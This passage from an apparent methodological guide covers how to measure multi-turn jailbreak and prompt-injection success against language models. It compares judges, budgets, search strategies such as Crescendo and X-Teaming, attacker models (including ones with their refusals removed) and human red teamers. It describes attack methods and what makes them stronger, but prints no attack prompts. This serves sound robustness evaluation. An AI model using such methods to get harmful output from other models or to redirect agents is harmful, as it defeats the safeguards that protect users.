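| Phi-3.5 mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The success rate on the same responses could be anywhere from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. The three language models used as judges are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger judges may miss fewer successes.

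Gao also added harmless text around responses that each judge had correctly judged harmful. A single refusal sentence at the start made the language-model judges change their verdict in 39% to 88% of cases, although the harmful content remained. HarmBench's classifier almost never changed its verdict. A target that apologises before it answers could therefore look safer under a language-model judge than one that answers directly. However, when Gao used the classifier's weights to optimise a string of characters to add after the response, the classifier changed its verdict on 21 of 30 responses that it had confidently and correctly judged harmful. An attack that optimises against an open classifier's score might similarly cause harmless responses to be judged harmful.

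Across the three studies, accuracy depended heavily on which responses were being judged. HarmBench's classifier was right 90% of the time on its own validation set, 88% on Mu's first set and as little as 45% on the responses that Schwinn and colleagues had filtered. A published accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will perform in a new test. Gao's results do not show how errors vary by attack or target.

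### Checking the judge

The tester can measure the judge's errors by having people label a sample of responses for each target and each attack. The labellers should not know which target or attack a response came from. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports such a check of a panel of three automated judges, using 600 labelled responses. The panel agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of the responses. Its false-positive rate was 4.6% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 3% on every other model. It missed 33% of the real successes in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity, so a comparison of success rates between the two would need to correct for this difference.

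Labellers should see responses that the judge rejected as well as ones it accepted. Suppose a judge accepts 100 of 1,000 responses. Labellers read 50 of the accepted responses and confirm 40, then read 50 of the 900 rejected ones and find 1 real success. This suggests that about 80 of the accepted responses and 18 of the rejected ones are real successes, which gives a corrected rate of 9.8%. If labellers had found 3 successes among the 50 rejected responses, the estimate would have been 13.4%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small sample of rejected responses.

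With known error rates, the tester can instead rearrange the formula for the expected ASR to estimate the true rate:

```
α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)
```

For the two targets in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, both 50%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the TPR must exceed the FPR. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when the two are close, small mistakes in measuring them change the result a lot. Using one set of labels to correct several targets assumes that the judge has the same error rates on all of them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to distribute the human labels that narrows it.

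The error rates must describe the whole set of responses. In the sample of 100 labels, the judge accepted 40 of 41 real successes and 10 of 59 failures, which suggests a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 17%. With these rates and an ASR of 10%, the formula gives a negative success rate. This happens because the judge accepted half of the responses in the sample but only a tenth of the whole set. After weighting the sample to match the whole set, the TPR is 82%, the FPR is 2.2% and the formula gives 9.8% again.

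Schwinn et al. and Gao use a simpler correction, multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. In the example this gives 8.0%, because it leaves out the successes that the judge missed. It can also overcorrect when an attack gets many responses per goal. If 22% of accepted responses are real successes and a goal has ten of them, the chance that at least one is real is 92%, assuming independence. The correction for such a test should use labels for whole goals, which people can assign by reading a goal's accepted responses until they find a real success. For a robust target with only a few accepted goals, people can read all of them.

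To try another judge without repeating the attack, the tester needs to have saved every response, including the refusals that the attacker deleted, and the conversation that led to each one. Running the original judge again on the same responses shows how often its verdicts change by chance. Running a second judge shows whether the ranking of the targets depends on the choice of judge. The responses on which the two judges disagree are worth labelling by hand, along with a random sample. The search ends when the in-loop judge declares a success, so re-judging cannot show how the target would have responded to further attempts. If the final judge rejects many of these successes, the tester has to rerun the attack on those goals with a stricter in-loop judge.

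## Choosing the search strategy

Once the budget and the judge are fixed, attacks differ only in their search strategy and in the attacker model that writes their messages. Search strategies vary in when the attacker writes its messages, how many plans it has, how it revises a failed message, and when it backtracks or starts over.

### How searches differ

Writing every message in advance takes little work and lets the tester send the same messages to every target. But if the target refuses at turn 2, the message at turn 3 may refer to an answer the target never gave. An attacker that writes each message after reading the last reply can avoid this problem and build on whatever the target has already given.

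Reading the target's replies can also weaken an attack. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, argue that a harmless reply can pull the next message away from the goal, a problem they call intent drift. They trained an attacker model to write the whole conversation in advance. On HarmBench, it succeeded on 79.8% of goals against GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 47.8% for Crescendo, which reads the replies. But only SEMA's attacker was specially trained, so the gap can't be attributed to planning in advance. The comparison is even less fair on the other two targets, because Crescendo wrote its messages while talking to GPT-4.1 mini and never adapted them to the target it was scored on.

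Drift also affects attacks that plan ahead. On the open model gpt-oss-20b, 91.7% of the final replies to ActorBreaker (called ActorAttack in the SEMA study) contained no refusal phrase, but a language-model judge counted only 3.2% as successes. Most of the conversations had ended on a harmless subject.

Preparing several plans, as X-Teaming and ActorBreaker do, helps only if the budget allows restarts. Attacks also differ in how they revise a failed message. In Zhang and colleagues' implementations, Crescendo, Chain of Attack and ActorBreaker rewrite the message based on the target's reply. Foot-in-the-Door can also insert an intermediate step between two messages that were too far apart. X-Teaming has a language model write a critique of the failed message and uses it to produce a new one.

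Crescendo's controller retries a turn if the judge gives the reply the lowest score and otherwise moves on. Chain of Attack's controller compares the reply with the previous reply and with one given without the conversation. It moves on if the reply is closer in meaning to the goal than both, goes back if it is further away than both, and otherwise retries. Going back keeps the earlier part of the conversation, unlike a restart, which discards all of it.

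A branching search tries several messages from the same point and continues from more than one of the replies. This can use up a budget quickly. With n branches at every turn and d turns, a full tree needs

```
n + n² + ... + n^d target calls
```

A search that tries four branches at each of five turns makes 1,364 calls without pruning, compared with five for a single conversation. Branching searches therefore prune the tree. *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) describes DialTree, an attack that drops branches that are badly formatted or off topic, then randomly keeps up to a fixed number of the rest at each turn. DialTree builds these trees only while training its attacker model. In the tests, it holds one unbranched conversation of up to five turns.

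### The ranking with budget and judge controlled

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang and colleagues varied the budget and the judge in separate experiments. They also controlled both at once, allowing ten interactions and counting only successes that all three judges accepted. The last column of this table gives the result for GPT-4o.

| ASR (%) on GPT-4o | Own judge, 50 interactions | Own judge, 10 | Three judges, 50 | Three judges, 10 |
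|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |

When each attack used its own judge and original budget, Chain of Attack ranked first, followed by X-Teaming, Foot-in-the-Door, Crescendo and ActorBreaker. When the judge and budget were controlled, Crescendo rose from fourth to first, Chain of Attack fell to third, and Foot-in-the-Door fell to last.

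Stricter judging alone put Chain of Attack third and Foot-in-the-Door last. Reducing the budget as well then put Crescendo ahead of X-Teaming. If only the budget had been reduced, Chain of Attack would still have ranked first, but by only two goals.

Crescendo also led on both sizes of Llama 3, with 63.5% on the larger and 45.9% on the smaller. X-Teaming came second, with 59.1% and 39.0%. On GPT-5, X-Teaming led with 25.2% and Crescendo came second with 18.3%. Chain of Attack was third on every target. The order of the last two attacks is less certain, since ActorBreaker succeeded on only three more goals than Foot-in-the-Door on GPT-4o and did worse than it on both Llama models.

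This ranking is fairer than the self-reported one, but it only shows which attack does best with ten interactions and one plan. For a developer worried about a patient attacker, the column for 50 interactions, where X-Teaming leads, is more relevant.

Each attack also kept its own in-loop judge. This probably hurt Foot-in-the-Door most, because its lenient judge could end the search too early. In the runs with ten interactions, Chain of Attack's judge accepted less than half as many of Foot-in-the-Door's results as Foot-in-the-Door's own judge did. Rerunning all five attacks with the same in-loop judge would be a better test of the search strategies.

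### Swapping one part at a time

To find out which parts of an attack matter, Zhang and colleagues started with Crescendo and replaced its parts with those of the other attacks. They tried the message generators first, then the refinement methods, then the flow controllers. They used the best version from each stage as the starting point for the next.

Crescendo's generator was the best of the five, and replacing it lowered the success rate substantially. Changing refinement or flow control had smaller effects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that message generation accounts for most of the variation in performance. They also note that the two strongest generators, Crescendo's and X-Teaming's, are the only two that write messages during the conversation. This fits the idea that reading the target's replies helps the attacker, although the generators also differ in other ways.

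The size of each effect depends on the starting point, because one part can change how useful another is. Suppose that a tester has two generators and two controllers with these success rates:

| | Controller without restarts | Controller with restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Generator with one plan | 50% | 55% |
| Generator with ten plans | 35% | 75% |

A tester who starts at the top left and swaps the generator sees the attack success rate fall by 15 points, and so returns to the one-plan generator. Swapping the controller then raises the rate by 5 points to 55%, where the search ends. The tester never tries the best combination, the ten-plan generator with the second controller, because the ten-plan generator did worse with the first controller, which could use only one of its plans.

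The interaction is the difference between the generator's effect with one controller and its effect with the other:

```
(75 − 55) − (35 − 50) = 35 points
```

Measuring the interaction between two stages with two options each requires testing all four combinations. *MT-JailBench* classifies the five attacks as having five generators, three kinds of refinement and three kinds of flow control, which makes 45 combinations. Working through one stage at a time requires testing only about nine. Zhang and colleagues say they did not intend to search the full space.

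In their last experiment, they combined Crescendo's generator with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control to make CrescendoX, then ran it and both original attacks on 21 targets. They controlled the budget and used the five-point judge for every result. The average success rate across targets was 71% for CrescendoX, 55% for Crescendo and 51% for X-Teaming.

CrescendoX shares its generator with Crescendo and its refinement and flow control with X-Teaming. Its 16-point gap with Crescendo therefore comes from refinement and flow control, and its 20-point gap with X-Teaming comes from the generator and its plans. In these comparisons, generation mattered only slightly more than the other two parts together, and it mattered less on 8 of the 21 targets, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. The larger role of generation in the swaps may therefore come mainly from the three weaker generators, all of which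 plan in advance.

The 21-target test leaves out the fourth combination, X-Teaming's generator with Crescendo's refinement and flow control, so it can't show the interaction either. The effect of a part also depends on the target. X-Teaming's refinement and flow control helped on 19 targets, but on the other two, both Claude models, CrescendoX did slightly worse than Crescendo.

### Repeating one plan or using many

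To test whether X-Teaming needs its pool of plans, Zhang and colleagues ran its generator and Crescendo's 15 times each, using X-Teaming's refinement and flow control with both. Crescendo's generator repeated its fixed plan at a temperature of 1.2 so that the conversations would vary randomly. X-Teaming's generator used a new plan for each run. After each run, the researchers removed the goals for which an attack had already succeeded.

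The fixed plan reached a high success rate within the first few runs. The pool's rate rose more slowly but was about equal by the end. Attacks on some goals never succeeded. A tester who stopped after two or three runs would conclude that the fixed plan was much better, and one who compared only the final rates would miss its early lead.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar the messages from different runs were. They used a model that turns text into numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity between messages, with higher scores meaning more similar. On GPT-4o, the average similarity of opening messages was 0.81 for the fixed plan and 0.77 for the pool. Over all turns, the averages were 0.82 and 0.81. On Llama 3 70B, the fixed plan and the pool had the same score over all turns to three decimal places. The pool gave the attacker more varied openings, but the conversations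 became more alike as they approached the same goal.

The experiment shows that a large pool of plans isn't always needed, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the pool, because the two methods used different generators. Crescendo's generator may write better messages, which would explain its fast start. A cleaner test would run X-Teaming's generator 15 times with one plan and 15 times with different plans. The final rates also don't show whether the two methods succeeded on the same goals. If each succeeded on some that the other missed, a tester would achieve more goals by using both, even though their rates are equal.

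### Whether extra turns help

Longer conversations usually succeed more often, but none of the main comparisons gives single-turn attacks the same number of target calls. *AutoAdv* reports the largest gain, from 35% with one turn to 86% with up to five, but this could come largely from the extra attempts.

*MultiBreak* found that the advantage of conversations over single prompts grew as conversations went from two turns to six. In the five categories of harm where single prompts did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by as much as 44.8 points. This comparison did not match the number of target calls either. The conversations and single prompts also came from different generators, and the benchmark had kept its conversations because they had already worked on a set of models. Selecting those five categories also tends to make the gain look larger.

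Guo and colleagues trained versions of DialTree with different turn limits. The success rate rose on all three targets as the limit increased from one turn to five, then fell slightly at seven. They did not give each version the same total number of calls to the target. In the full version of the attack, the reply was harmful in 26.1% of conversations at the first turn and 60% at the fourth, but using the same number of calls to start new conversations might also have succeeded.

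SEMA provides better evidence that earlier turns can prepare for later ones, because only the last reply counts. With one attempt per goal, a seven-turn conversation has one chance to succeed, just as a single message does. Feng and colleagues trained SEMA with limits of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 turns, and the success rate on Qwen2.5 3B was highest at 7. The gain over one turn can't come from extra chances within the conversation. However, the comparison didn't match the total number of calls to the target, and seven separate messages might have done as well as one seven-turn conversation.

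DialTree's lower success rate at seven turns and SEMA's at ten probably have more to do with training than with the targets, since each turn limit required training a new attacker. Guo and colleagues suspect that a reward given only at the end of a long conversation is too weak a signal to learn from. The SEMA study suggests that its small attacker model couldn't write ten good messages.

Another result from the SEMA study nearly matches a multi-turn attack with a single-message attack on the number of target calls. On GPT-4.1 mini, SEMA achieved 96.8% of HarmBench goals with five conversations per goal, while Jailbreak-R1, the single-message attack, achieved 93.5% with 50 messages. If SEMA's conversations had at most ten turns, the longest limit in the turn experiment, it did at least as well with no more than 50 calls. The two attackers were trained differently, so the result doesn't show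 how much of SEMA's advantage came from using multiple turns.

Other studies found that extra turns added less. *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) trained an attacker to make an AI agent misuse its tools. The attacker's success rate in training peaked at 73.1% with one turn and 77.4% with up to three. The comparison did not match the number of calls to the target, and the single-turn attacker could write longer messages, but both versions ended up sending short, direct instructions. Making an agent misuse a tool is a different task from making a model write a harmful answer, so the small gap may not carry over to ordinary jailbreak tests.

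In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to choose among persuasion techniques over five turns. On all four targets, at least half of the successful conversations succeeded at the first turn. This is partly because the researchers divided the reward for a success by the turn number during training. When they removed this division, successes came later and the average success rate on Qwen2.5 7B fell from 93.0% to 90.4%. They did not run a single-turn attack with the same number of calls to the target.

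Their figures do allow a rough check on whether the second turn was more than a repeat of the first. Suppose that the attacker had instead sent another opening message in a fresh conversation, with the same chance of success on each goal. By the formula for repeated attempts, if a share s of goals succeeds on the first try, the share that succeeds within two independent tries is at most

```
1 − (1 − s)²
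```

The true figure is lower if goals differ in difficulty.

| Target | Success by turn 1 | Success by turn 2 | Most that two independent tries could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2% | 78.3% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.5% | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.3% | 79.9% | 87.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.2% | 91.0% | 86.4% |

On Mistral, the second turn brought more successes than a second independent opening could have, so continuing the conversation probably helped. On the other three targets, it brought fewer than the most a second opening could have, so either strategy could be better. A tester can make the same check on any attack by recording the turn of its first success, but has to run the fresh openings and compare the success rates directly to know which strategy works better.

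### Whether branching helps

The evidence on branching concerns its use during training. Guo and colleagues trained DialTree with one, two and four branches at each turn, and its success rate rose with each increase. Tree-based training also gave a success rate 9.8 points higher, on average over three targets, than training on separate conversations. DialTree does not branch in the final test, so all versions had the same limit on target calls there. Guo and colleagues do not report matching the number of calls made in training, so some of the gain may come from more practice.

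Adding branches made the training conversations more varied only up to a point. Their Self-BLEU score, a measure of overlap in wording that is lower for more varied text, fell from 0.55 with one branch to 0.16 with four, then rose to 0.27 with eight as the branches began to repeat each other. Pruning mattered more than branching. Without the filters for format and topic, the average success rate dropped by 25 points because the attacker learned from many unproductive conversations.

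These results don't show that a tester should branch during a test. An attack that tries four messages at each turn and continues from the best reply makes 20 calls to the target model over five turns. A fair comparison would be four separate five-turn conversations, which also use 20 calls.

### Choosing a small set

No search strategy was best on every target, so a comparison between models needs several. Running every published attack would be expensive, and many are close variants of each other. A reasonable starting set has four members:

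- **The bare request, repeated.** It shows how much of each attack's success repetition alone could produce.
- **A conversation written in advance.** Every target receives the same messages, so differences between targets can't come from the attacker's adapting better to one of them.
- **A response-driven attack with one plan.** Crescendo is a good choice because it did well with ten interactions and lost little when the budget shrank.
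- **An attack with several plans and restarts.** X-Teaming did better than Crescendo on GPT-5 and at the larger budget.

All four strategies should use the same final judge and the same number of target calls per goal. The three that need an attacker model should use the same one where possible, and any that use an in-loop judge should use the same in-loop judge. If an attack works only with its own specially trained attacker, as SEMA does, its result measures the whole pipeline rather than the search strategy.

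A pilot run can show whether the strategies succeed on different goals. Suppose strategy A reaches 60 of 100 goals, B reaches 55 and C reaches 35. If 50 of B's goals are among A's, adding B brings the total to 65. If only 20 of C's goals are among A's, adding C brings it to 75. C is then the better second choice, although it is the weakest of the three on its own. The tester can keep adding whichever strategy reaches the most new goals and stop when the next one would add only a few. Because repeating A would also reach some new goals by chance, the pilot should include a second run of A for comparison.

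The pilot should use different targets from those in the final comparison, and preferably different goals. A tester who picks strategies after seeing how they perform on the compared models could, even unintentionally, pick the ones that make a particular model look safe. For the same reason, the tester should settle the list of strategies before the main run and report the result of every one.

The share of goals that at least one strategy reached is also worth reporting, together with the total number of target calls per goal. If four strategies each use 25 target calls per goal, the combined rate reflects 100 calls, so the tester should compare it with the best single strategy's rate at 100 calls, not 25.

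## Choosing the attacker model

The same search strategy can give very different success rates depending on the model or person carrying it out. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four attacker models the same instructions for a ten-turn conversation and tested each one against nine target models with 70 goals. They counted only replies with the highest harm score as successes. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on at least one target for 90% of goals, Grok 3 Mini for 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71% and Qwen3 235B for 13%.

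As an attacker, Qwen3 235B often explained its tactics to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. A tester who used only this attacker would have judged the nine targets to be much safer than tests with the other three attackers showed.

### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues measured how much of this variation general capability explains. They ran PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, using 22 attacker models, 50 HarmBench goals and up to 25 attempts per goal. For each pair, they used the highest success rate that any of the attacks achieved. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics.

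An attacker's average success rate across targets rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. More capable targets were harder to jailbreak. The highest success rate any attacker achieved on a target fell slowly as the target's MMLU-Pro score approached 0.62, the score of the strongest attacker, and quickly above that. The link between attacker capability and success also held for PAIR on a second set of 50 harmful requests, where every attacker succeeded more often.

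For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a line that predicts the success rate from the gap between the two scores:

```
logit(p)   = ln[p / (1 − p)]
gap        = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)
logit(ASR) = k × gap + b
```

The slope k determines how fast success rises with the gap, and b determines the success rate when attacker and target have equal scores. The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so an improvement from 0.89 to 0.99 is a larger change on the logit scale than one from 0.20 to 0.30.

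Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.41 as a target. Its fitted values, based on the higher of the PAIR and Crescendo rates, were k = 1.45 and b = −0.43. For Qwen2.5 72B, an attacker with a score of 0.62, the prediction is

```
gap        = 0.49 − (−0.36) = 0.85
logit(ASR) = 1.45 × 0.85 − 0.43 = 0.80
ASR        = 1 / (1 + e^−0.80) = 69%
```

The same line predicts 47% for Qwen2.5 7B, which scored 0.46, and 14% for Vicuna 7B, which scored 0.21. The target and its safety training are the same in all three cases.

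The line explained 75% of the variation in success rates on Llama 3.1 8B, but less than half on o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These four targets were more capable than every attacker in the study. Panfilov and colleagues also ran fewer types of attack on them, leaving out Crescendo and PAP for all closed models. Those two attacks did relatively well on robust targets, so omitting them may have exaggerated the drop in success on the most capable models.

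The results also complicate comparisons between search strategies. Crescendo did worse overall than PAIR and TAP with about the same number of attempts. Panfilov and colleagues attribute its original success to the GPT-4 attacker its developers used. They did not test this by running GPT-4 as the attacker, but any published success rate for Crescendo was still measured with a particular attacker model.

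### What capability scores leave out

Four early Llama models (the three sizes of Llama 2, and Llama 3 8B) were far more robust than their MMLU-Pro scores would suggest. Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B were about equally capable, scoring 0.21 and 0.22. With Qwen2.5 72B as the attacker, the fitted lines predict a success rate of 12% on Llama 2 7B and 93% on Vicuna 7B. The line for Llama 2 7B fits badly, so the 12% is rough, but the poor fit can't explain such a large difference.

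Panfilov and colleagues suspect that safety training explains why Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B depart from the general trend. Llama 2 models refuse many requests, including some harmless ones, and Llama 3 8B seems to have been trained on attacks. Later Llama models follow the trend again. Developers rarely publish how much safety training a model received, so MMLU-Pro scores have to serve as a proxy for a target's defences as well as its general ability.

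Training can also make an attacker much stronger than its general capability suggests. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), training Qwen2.5 7B to attack raised its success rate on HarmBench goals from 37.0% to 84.5% in multi-turn attacks on GPT-4.1. Qwen2.5 14B, which is twice the size, reached 60.0% without this training.

Even among attackers without special training, the largest is not always the most successful. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) used the same procedure with eight attackers, but it tested the faithfulness of answers rather than compliance with harmful requests. With Llama 3.1 70B as the target, success ranged from 1.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 13.0% for Phi-3.5 mini, the smallest attacker. Qwen2 72B, the largest, reached 7.3%.

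The order of the targets also changed with the attacker. Six of the attackers succeeded less often on Llama 3.1 70B than on Llama 3.1 8B, while Phi-3.5 mini and Qwen2 72B succeeded more often on the larger model. Every gap was under three points, so this is weak evidence of a real reversal.

Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlated more strongly with the attacker's scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, than with its scores on the science and engineering parts. They suggest that good attackers may rely on persuasion. A multiple-choice exam does not measure persuasion directly, so a short pilot on a few targets is a better guide to an attacker's strength than an exam score.

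### Attackers that refuse

When an attacker model refuses to pursue a goal, the result looks the same as if the target had resisted the attack. If an attacker would succeed on 60 of 100 goals but declines 30% of the goals at random, the expected ASR falls from 60% to 42%.

The attacker's refusals can also distort a comparison between targets. Hagendorff and colleagues observed that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew on ethical grounds once it recognised that the jailbreak was working. An attacker like this may refuse most often on the weakest targets. Suppose it could reach 80 of 100 goals on one target and 40 on another, but withdraws too early on 30 of the 80 and 5 of the 40. The measured rates would be 50% and 35%, a difference of 15 points instead of 40.

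Panfilov and colleagues avoided this problem by removing their attackers' safety training, then checked that the attackers' MMLU-Pro scores had changed by no more than about four points. But two of the Qwen2.5 models dropped by 18 points on a test of following instructions. Some modified attackers also tended to answer the harmful request themselves instead of writing a message to the target, and reducing this tendency took further training.

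He et al. chose attacker models with downloadable weights, which do not depend on a provider's safety filters. They repeated their evaluation with a second attacker of similar size.

An attacker that never refuses may still be weak. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a version of Qwen2.5 14B with its refusals removed achieved 55.0% of HarmBench goals on GPT-4.1, compared with 60.0% for the unmodified model. A version of Llama 3.1 8B without refusals achieved only 13.5%.

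Testers can check for the problem by counting how many of the attacker's messages to each target are refusals, empty or off task. If the counts are high, a second attacker should try the affected goals. Dropping those goals instead would leave each target with a different test set, unless the tester drops the same goals for every target. Even then, the remaining goals may be the milder ones.

### Human attackers

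In 2024, people were far more successful than the automated attacks that developers commonly used to test defences. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI asked experienced red teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B on 240 HarmBench goals. Up to three people tried each goal, and each had 30 minutes. The automated attacks were all single-turn.

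| Defence | People | Best automated attack | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

According to the study's summary, human attackers achieved success rates above 70% against defences with reported single-digit rates under automated single-turn attacks. They did exceed 70% on three of the four defences, but reached 51.7% on RR. The type of attacker also changed the ranking, as CYGNET looked safer than RR under automated attacks but less safe under human attacks. However, the automated results for CYGNET come from its developers, who may have used a different system prompt.

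The gap between the human and automated success rates in Li and colleagues' study does not measure how much better people were than models at the same task. More than 90% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench goals took more than one turn, while the automated attacks were limited to one. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, because its code was not yet available. They also warn against a one-to-one comparison because they limited people by time and the automated attacks by steps or computation.

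A year later, people still seemed to have the advantage. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) said that people consistently outperformed automated methods in evaluations of leading models. The study included a human red-teaming competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

By mid-2026, an automated attacker had outperformed people on at least one task. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) described an OpenAI model trained to attack other models. They tested it on prompt injection. Unlike a jailbreak, where the attacker is the user, prompt injection involves a third party who hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

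Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from a 2025 competition and replaced the attacks people had written with new ones that models wrote against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without first trying it on the target. It did better when it could practise on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. The researchers add that people may still find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

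### The forecast for human red-teaming

Panfilov and colleagues predicted that human red teamers will become less effective at jailbreaking models as those models grow more capable. They treated a human red teamer as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898 and extended the fitted trend to future targets. The predicted success rate keeps falling as the targets' scores pass the human score.

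The direction of the forecast follows from the model, but its level is uncertain. The line used for the forecast implies a 31% success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. The median of the b values listed for individual targets, excluding the four outliers, implies 77%.

Some results from 2026 fit the forecast. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the 2025 competition on the newer GPT-5.6, none succeeded, although the grader wrongly counted one as a success. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that human attacks from a public competition succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They conclude that human red-teaming may soon stop finding much.

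Replaying old attacks is a weak test of what people can do now, because the attackers wrote them for other models and had no chance to adapt to the new ones. Attacks often fail when moved to a different target. For example, those that an early version of GPT-Red found against one model did not always work on the eight others it trained against. A stronger test would give people equal time on an old and a new target and let them write new attacks for each.

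The cause of the decline is also unclear. The forecast attributes it to rising general capability, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks generated by GPT-Red, which could also explain it. People can improve too, by learning from each other and by using AI models, and a fixed score of 0.898 doesn't include that improvement. These 2026 results also concern prompt injection, so they are only indirect evidence about multi-turn jailbreaks.

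### When the attacker ages

A fixed attacker, like the fixed human in the forecast, can make newer targets look safer than they are against current attackers. Suppose a tester keeps using an attacker with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.62 while the target's score rises from 0.50 to 0.80. With the k and b fitted for Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted success rate drops from 57% to 15%. But if real attackers have meanwhile moved to a model that scores 0.87, their predicted success rate on the new target is 58%, about the same as the old attacker's rate on the old target.

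Updating the attacker, however, makes new scores impossible to compare with old ones. Kurakin and colleagues separated the attacker's effect on scores from the target's by running several attacker models on the same targets with the same search procedure, in which 16 agents work together and share notes. The attacker had to make the target agent call a particular tool unrelated to the user's task, so a program could check success without a language-model judge. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which the attack succeeded within 150 attempts.

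| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |

Gemini 4 Argon looks completely robust against any of the three older attacker models. The newest attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios, and in 34 when the limit was raised to 320 attempts. Gemini 4 Argon is still much more robust than Gemini 3.8 Flash against the newest attacker, so its better score is not due only to an outdated attacker.

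Changing the attacker and the target at the same time can produce a false trend. If a tester had scored Gemini 3.7 Flash with the oldest attacker and Gemini 3.8 Flash with the newest, the attack success rate would have risen from 21% to 66%. When either attacker is used on both targets, the rates differ by only three points, and which target has the higher rate depends on the attacker.

To bridge the two versions of a test, the tester runs both attackers on both the old and the new target, with the same goals, budget and final judge. This takes four runs:

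- **Old attacker, old target.** This should roughly reproduce the published score. If it does not, something else has changed, such as the judge or the hosted version of the target.
- **Old attacker, new target.** Compared with the first run, this shows how the targets differ under the old attacker.
- **New attacker, old target.** Compared with the first run, this shows how much stronger the new attacker is.
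- **New attacker, new target.** Compared with the third run, this shows how the targets differ under the new attacker.

The tester cannot convert old scores by adding a fixed number of points. Replacing the oldest attacker with the newest raised the rate by 48 points on Gemini 3.7 Flash, but by 14 on Gemini 3.6 Flash and 4 on Kimi K3, where there was little room left to rise. The increase was more even on the logit scale, which allows for this ceiling. It was between 1.8 and 2.2 for five of the six targets on which the old attacker had any success, including two open models not shown in the table, and 0.6 for the sixth, Kimi K3. Logit changes are imprecise when rates are near 100%, because with 100 scenarios a single extra failure can change the logit by 0.7.

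A conversion based on several targets can therefore give a rough idea of how an old target would score today, but the tester should mark it as an estimate and rerun the target where possible. The conversion does not work for a target with a 0% success rate under the old attacker, because the logit of zero is undefined. Testing such a target with the old attacker can detect a large decline in robustness but no further improvement. The bridge should include targets on which both attackers succeed some of the time, so the tester needs to build it before the old attacker's success rate falls to zero on every target of interest.

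Bridging also requires access to the old attacker and the old targets. Kurakin and colleagues could not reproduce most published adaptive attackers, because researchers often withhold the code or the attacker model for fear of misuse. Providers can also change or withdraw hosted models. Testers should therefore use a downloadable model for at least one attacker in a long-running test, and store it with its settings and the code that runs it. They can add a second, regularly updated attacker to measure how well the same targets resist current models.

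## Comparing target models under several attacks

After choosing the goals, budget, judge, search strategies and attacker model, the tester has to define each target and then run the same attacks on all of them.

### Defining the target

The target can be a model alone or a deployed system that includes the provider's filters. Anthropic offers one model in both forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 has the same capabilities as Fable 5 but lacks the safety classifiers that can decline a request. Testers can use Mythos 5 to see how the model behaves by itself and Fable 5 to see what most users could get from it.

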